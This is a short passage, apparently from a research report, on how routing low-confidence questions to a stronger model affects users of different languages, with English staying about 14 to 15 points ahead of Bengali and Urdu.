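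The effect on users depends on where the system sends questions when the model's confidence is low. In the earlier test of digital assistants, these requests went to a person, which could delay an answer that the model already had right. Here they go to a better model, so the users who lose out are those whose wrong answers are given high confidence and are not passed on. Sending an equal share of each language's questions to the better model removes the difference in access and hardly lowers overall accuracy, but English remains about 14 points ahead of Bengali and 15 ahead of Urdu.
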